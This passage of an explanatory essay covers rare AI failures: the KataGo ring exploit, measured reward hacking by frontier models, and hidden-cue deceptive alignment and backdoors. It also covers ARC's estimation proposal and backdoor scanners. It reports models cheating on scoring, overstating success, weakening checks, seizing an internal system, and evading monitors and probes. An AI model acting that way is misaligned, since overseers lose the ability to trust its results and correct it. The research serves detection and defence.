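Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 positions per move, and at 10 million a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

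Both opponents lose to human amateurs, which helps explain why KataGo was unprepared for them. KataGo learned by playing against itself, with both sides trying to play well. A strong player has little reason to steer the game towards these rings, so self-play rarely produced them. An idealized form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but actual self-play can leave gaps like those in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another.

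The reference distribution matters here too. In every self-play game, one copy of KataGo loses, so losses are common under the self-play distribution. The most likely loss is presumably a close, well-played game, so searching for it would not reveal the ring.

Humans could easily exploit the weakness once it was known. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The trained opponent transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, but humans have beaten both with the same method.

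KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined 32 positions per move. After more training, the opponent won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 percent of 40 games when it examined 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way. The defence meant that the opponent needed more training, but it didn't remove the weakness. These results date from mid-2023 and don't show whether today's KataGo is still vulnerable.

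### How often frontier models cheat

Language models in training now also learn from automatically scored tasks, especially programming tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models, measured how often this leads to cheating. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on a broad collection of software tasks, but in at least 30 percent of runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run.

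METR suggests that the research tasks invited cheating because the model could see how the scoring worked, and that the tasks' difficulty may also have contributed. The tilting formula gives a reason to think difficulty matters. If a test only passes or fails, an honest pass and a successful cheat earn the same reward, so tilting makes both more likely by the same factor. The share of passes that are cheats therefore stays the same as under the starting model, whatever the value of β. If the starting model solves an easy task honestly half the time and cheats on it one time in 1,000, that share is 0.2 percent. If it solves a hard task honestly one time in 10,000 and cheats just as often as on the easy one, the share is 91 percent. This fits a benchmark result reported by Rogero, in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

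Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped on one task. It planned to cheat in 80 percent of 20 attempts with the original instructions, 80 percent when told not to cheat, and 95 percent when told to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few attempts, the increase to 95 percent could be due to chance. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times, so ignorance of what the user wanted can't explain that plan.

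A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheats counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

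Other figures depend on how cheating is defined. Rogero cites the coding company Cursor's review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover a benchmark's answers, two of which succeeded. A study of real coding sessions found that nearly 2 percent contained severe cases of models overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more.

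The newest results differ widely between developers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the safety company Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, so a low rate is weak evidence about how a model would behave when offered exploits that those scenarios don't include.

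A low rate can also mean that a model has learned to cheat where nobody notices. METR warned about this in both reports, and wrote in 2026 that a large drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried. Suppose developers give no reward for cheats that a monitor catches, and the starting model is 1,000 times less likely to produce a cheat the monitor misses than one it catches. If the missed cheat earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the caught cheat by about 22,000, so hidden cheats outnumber visible ones by about 22 to 1. METR therefore prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring, then fix them.

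### Rare from the start, or newly learned?

A language model gives every possible text, including every exploit, some probability above zero, but training can reward only what the policy does. In a run of ten million attempts, an exploit with a starting probability of one in a million will turn up about ten times, and training can amplify it. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will almost certainly never turn up by itself, even if the formula for the best policy gives it a high probability.

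Training can still reach such an exploit in stages. Suppose the exploit has five steps, each with a probability of one in a million once the previous step is in place, and each step earns a little extra reward. Training makes the first step common, then finds the second, and continues until all five are in place. The starting model gives the full exploit a probability of 10^-30 (69 nats), so no feasible number of samples from that model would have shown it. An instanton calculated under the starting model is a useful guide to exploits that can be found by sampling from that model. For an exploit built up in stages, the intermediate rewards matter more than the starting probability.

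KataGo's opponents clearly belong to the second kind. Wang and colleagues started with randomly initialized networks and trained them first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones. This resembles multilevel splitting, except that multilevel splitting also estimates the probability of reaching each level.

The evidence for language models is less clear. METR reads o3's cheating as a habit learned in training, because METR's evaluations don't reward the model for a high score. Rogero cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over human instructions during training. Training may have amplified something the starting model already did occasionally. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 looks more like learning in stages. Over more than two months, models in training misused an internal system, at first to pass messages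 and later to gain control of it. After OpenAI closed that route, the models found another within days. Rogero doesn't say how likely any of these steps was before training.

Developers could measure this, because they have both the starting model and the trained one. They could run the starting model on the same tasks with the same tools. If it never cheats in 10,000 runs, its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. To measure lower rates, they could use the trained model as an importance sampler, weighting each of its cheats by π₀(x)/π(x). As with the unsafe variants of chatbots, the estimate would be noisy for long runs and would miss any kind of cheating that the trained model no longer produces.

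If the starting model cheats once in 100,000 runs, testers can look for its exploits and fix the scoring before training begins. If it cheats at a rate of only 10⁻³⁰ per run, they have to watch for the intermediate steps during training.

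## Models that misbehave only on a hidden cue

Some models may have learned to misbehave only when a particular cue appears. Random tests will almost never include the cue, and a search may not find it either. Hilton gives the example of a model that works out the current year from every input, perhaps from the dates on news articles. It does exactly what its developers want until 2032, and something completely different from then on.

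This is an example of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a cue that somebody deliberately put into the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do a certain harmful thing if a certain phrase appears.

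In the 2032 example, the failure set stays the same but the reference distribution changes. The probability of failure is close to zero for inputs from 2026 and close to one for inputs from 2032, although no attacker chose any of them. Under a rate function based on today's inputs, this failure would look extremely unlikely right up to the year it becomes the normal outcome.

### Estimating without a failing input

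Wu and Hilton refer to a longer argument that Mark Xu made for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024. Xu starts from a weakness of adversarial training, which can correct only the failures that testers find. For the 2032 model, testers would have to write inputs from which it would infer that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on some articles probably wouldn't work, because a capable model would detect other details that don't fit.

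Under this proposal, testers would describe a distribution of inputs instead of looking for a single failing one. The distribution would be wide enough to give every input the model might receive in use some probability, however small. Testers would then use the model's internals to estimate the probability of a catastrophe under that distribution. Hilton suggests building the distribution by randomizing whatever the testers can't get right. If they don't know who will be president in 2032, they randomize the name, then do the same for other details. The distribution would then include an article that would convince the model, even if nobody knows which one.

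Suppose a convincing article needs 20 correct details, each with 1,000 options. Only one article in 10⁶⁰ is convincing, so sampling has practically no chance of finding one. But if testers could see that 20 units in the network each detect one detail, and that the model misbehaves when all 20 are active, they could multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻⁶⁰ without sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a smaller example, with three independent conditions that each hold one time in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to see all three conditions hold at once.

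### A known probability but no known input

Wu and Hilton use a hash function to show that estimating the probability of a failure can be much easier than finding an input that causes it. A hash function turns an input into a short string of bits and is quick to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a model fails only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one particular 256-bit string. Finding such an input would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts. But the probability of failure is easy to estimate. It is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸, if the hash behaves like a random string.

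The instanton here is the most likely input with the required hash, and finding it is at least as hard as finding any failing input. Gradients don't help, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the hash. Multilevel splitting needs near misses that lead towards failure, but an almost correct hash doesn't help choose which input to try next. Importance sampling would return an estimate of zero, as it often did for the small transformers.

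The same problem can be easy to solve using the network's activations. If 256 activations hold the bits of the hash, the activation pattern that causes failure is the required string. Treating the bits as independent coin tosses gives the right probability of failure, but knowing the pattern doesn't reveal an input that produces it.

Such an estimate is an unproven best guess. If the inputs are also 256 bits long, a random function would never output about 37 percent of possible hashes. The true probability of each of those hashes is zero, and 2⁻²⁵⁶ is correct only as an average over all hashes. ARC accepts unproven estimates because it doubts that anyone can prove useful limits on the behaviour of large networks.

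### Does a wide distribution describe any real use?

In the example with 20 details, the failure probability under the wide distribution is 10⁻⁶⁰, but the model would fail almost every time in 2032. An audience member asked Hilton why a probability under one distribution should be informative about a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since testers always have to come up with plausible situations.

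A simple bound shows how the number could still be useful. Let P be the wide distribution and Q the distribution in actual use. If no input is more than K times as likely under Q as under P, then

Q(A) ≤ K × P(A)

If real inputs in 2032 are distributed over the convincing articles as they are under P, K is 10⁶⁰. To guarantee fewer than one failure in a million, developers would need P(A) below 10⁻⁶⁶. The estimate is therefore meaningless as a failure rate, but it could work as a training target or a way to compare models if it is accurate at such small values.

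The cue could also be something that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Hilton suggests that testers could describe the distribution of such inputs indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, without having to produce one. But they would still have to think of the puzzle. ARC's more ambitious hope is for estimates that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but nobody has a method for that yet.

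### Catastrophes by accident

Most inputs in a wide distribution are strange, and even a harmless model may do strange things on them. If a harmless model did something that counted as a catastrophe on one input in 10⁵⁰, these accidents would be far more common than a cue with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and would hide it. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

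Such a definition may be possible because large-scale harm usually takes a complicated series of actions. If a plan needs 100 correct choices and each has a one in ten chance of being made by accident, the probability of completing the whole plan by accident is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far below 10⁻⁶⁰.

But something has to decide whether an output meets the definition, and ARC expects to use another AI system for this. Like an image classifier, this detector may have adversarial examples, which in this case are harmless outputs that it labels as catastrophes. If harmless models produce them too often, the estimate can't separate harmless models from deceptive ones. Missed catastrophes matter less, as long as the detector has some chance of recognizing each one. A detector that catches one in a million would reduce the estimate from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁶, which is still above 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if a deceptive model can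 identify catastrophes that the detector never recognizes, it can restrict itself to those.

### Can a model defeat the estimate?

A critic of the proposal imagines a model that waits to misbehave until somebody factors a famous 2,048-bit number, and runs several checks to make sure the news is real. Suppose each of five checks passes on one input in a thousand. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ for the chance that all five pass. But real news makes them all pass together, so if one input in a thousand contains real news, the estimate is a trillion times too low. A defender of the proposal conceded in reply that everything was unlikely to work out as hoped.

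The cue could also depend on a calculation that is too hard to analyse. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input satisfies 100 logical conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no values. If somebody picked the conditions at random, the average probability that a random input satisfies them all is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This estimate could be badly wrong if somebody chose the conditions so that many inputs satisfy them, or none do, and no known method can efficiently count the inputs that satisfy a long list of conditions.

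Training also sets a network's weights, so treating them as random would give a poor estimate. A researcher at ARC proposes recording each new structure as it forms in the weights during training and giving this record to the estimator as "advice".

Results from cryptography suggest that some such advice is necessary. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) summarizes work by Goldwasser and colleagues on two kinds of auditor. The first can only run the model. An attacker can hide a backdoor from this auditor in any class of model by making the model misbehave only on inputs with a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key. The second auditor sees the training data and every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from this auditor in one simple type of model, random Fourier features,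 if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second result to neural networks and, in theory, to language models. It assumes that training ends with obfuscation, a step that scrambles the finished program so that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. Ordinary training doesn't include this step, so the result doesn't show that today's chatbots could hide a backdoor this well.

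These proofs rule out any efficient way to tell a clean model from a backdoored one, so an efficient estimator can't give noticeably different answers for the two. Hilton accepts that an estimator may need advice that points out the backdoor. A developer could try to collect this advice while training a model, but someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger can't, because they didn't observe its training.

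### What planted triggers have shown

Researchers have trained language models to misbehave on a trigger so that they can test defences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training made them harder to detect, probably because it taught the models to ignore inputs that only resembled the trigger. The set of inputs that cause failure would then shrink towards the exact trigger, which an attacker already knows.

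Without such training, a model may respond to much more than its trigger. One trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. Five tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would match it about once in 3 × 10²³ tries. But in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor. Such bars are common in plain-text tables, so the failure set was far larger than the designers intended. Larger Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

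Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without searching through possible inputs. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model often reproduces training examples in response. Backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well, including the trigger. The trigger is therefore common among the 510 outputs the scanner collects, even though it is extremely rare among random inputs. The scanner then extracts the phrases that recur and tests each one for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers.

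AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that Microsoft's scanner for backdoors raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. The scanner works mainly on triggers that are fixed phrases. It also relies on models reproducing poisoned training examples, and a model that became deceptive without poisoned data would have none to reproduce.

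In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are ideas instead of phrases, such as any mention of fruit. Their methods assume that the auditor knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. The most successful method searches for a small change to the model's internal activations that produces the behaviour, then checks which concepts the change resembles. Because it penalizes large changes, the method is close to an instanton search inside the network. In a blind test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, it helped one researcher discover the trigger a colleague had chosen, which was astrology combined with prophetic language.

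The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found pushes that made the model warn about bananas, but these pushes had no recognizable connection to peanuts. A small push inside a network can apparently cause a failure without resembling the cue that triggers it in practice.

Partial clues may still help an auditor. On a Llama-2 model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester would have learned the trigger's subject from them.

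Detecting misbehaviour as it begins seems easier than finding its cause in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes linear probes that read the activations of deliberately backdoored models and distinguish prompts containing the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly, sometimes without any information about the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This limits their use in an audit, but a monitor running in 2032 would receive those prompts from users. However, an attacker who knows the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

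Some backdoors may also produce ordinary-looking activity inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models of up to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to another language. The trigger uses some of the components the models normally use for that language, so a defence that looks for unusual activity might miss it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suppressed the switch by removing selected internal features, but its researchers already knew the triggers.

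*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations instead of inputs, improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown. This fits the argument that developers can sometimes correct a failure without finding an input that causes it.

### Estimates from the weights alone

The estimation methods tested on small transformers, such as quadratic logit decomposition and the multilevel splitting of Parulekar and Liu, don't need a failing input, but they start from activations on ordinary prompts. A unit that responds only to evidence that the year is 2032 would be inactive on all of those prompts, so these methods would have nothing to extrapolate from.

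Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on rare outputs, is a different person.) They study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The inputs follow a bell curve, and the method calculates from the weights how each layer changes their distribution. It tracks average activations, how activations vary together, and higher-order "cumulants", which measure departures from a bell curve.

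In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The rare-event test was to estimate how often a unit's value exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method had a typical error under 30 percent of the true value at probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling with the same computation has a typical error of about 1,000 percent at that probability, which is worse than always guessing zero. The method beat every alternative tested at probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

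However, these networks had random weights, so training had not put a hidden cue in any of them. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is reliable only while the weights are random. They expect that networks shaped by training or by an adversary will require a record of how they were shaped.

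*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. ARC has so far reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. Chatbots add another difficulty because no formula describes the prompts people type. ARC would have to learn the distribution of prompts from examples, and it has done little concrete work on this problem.
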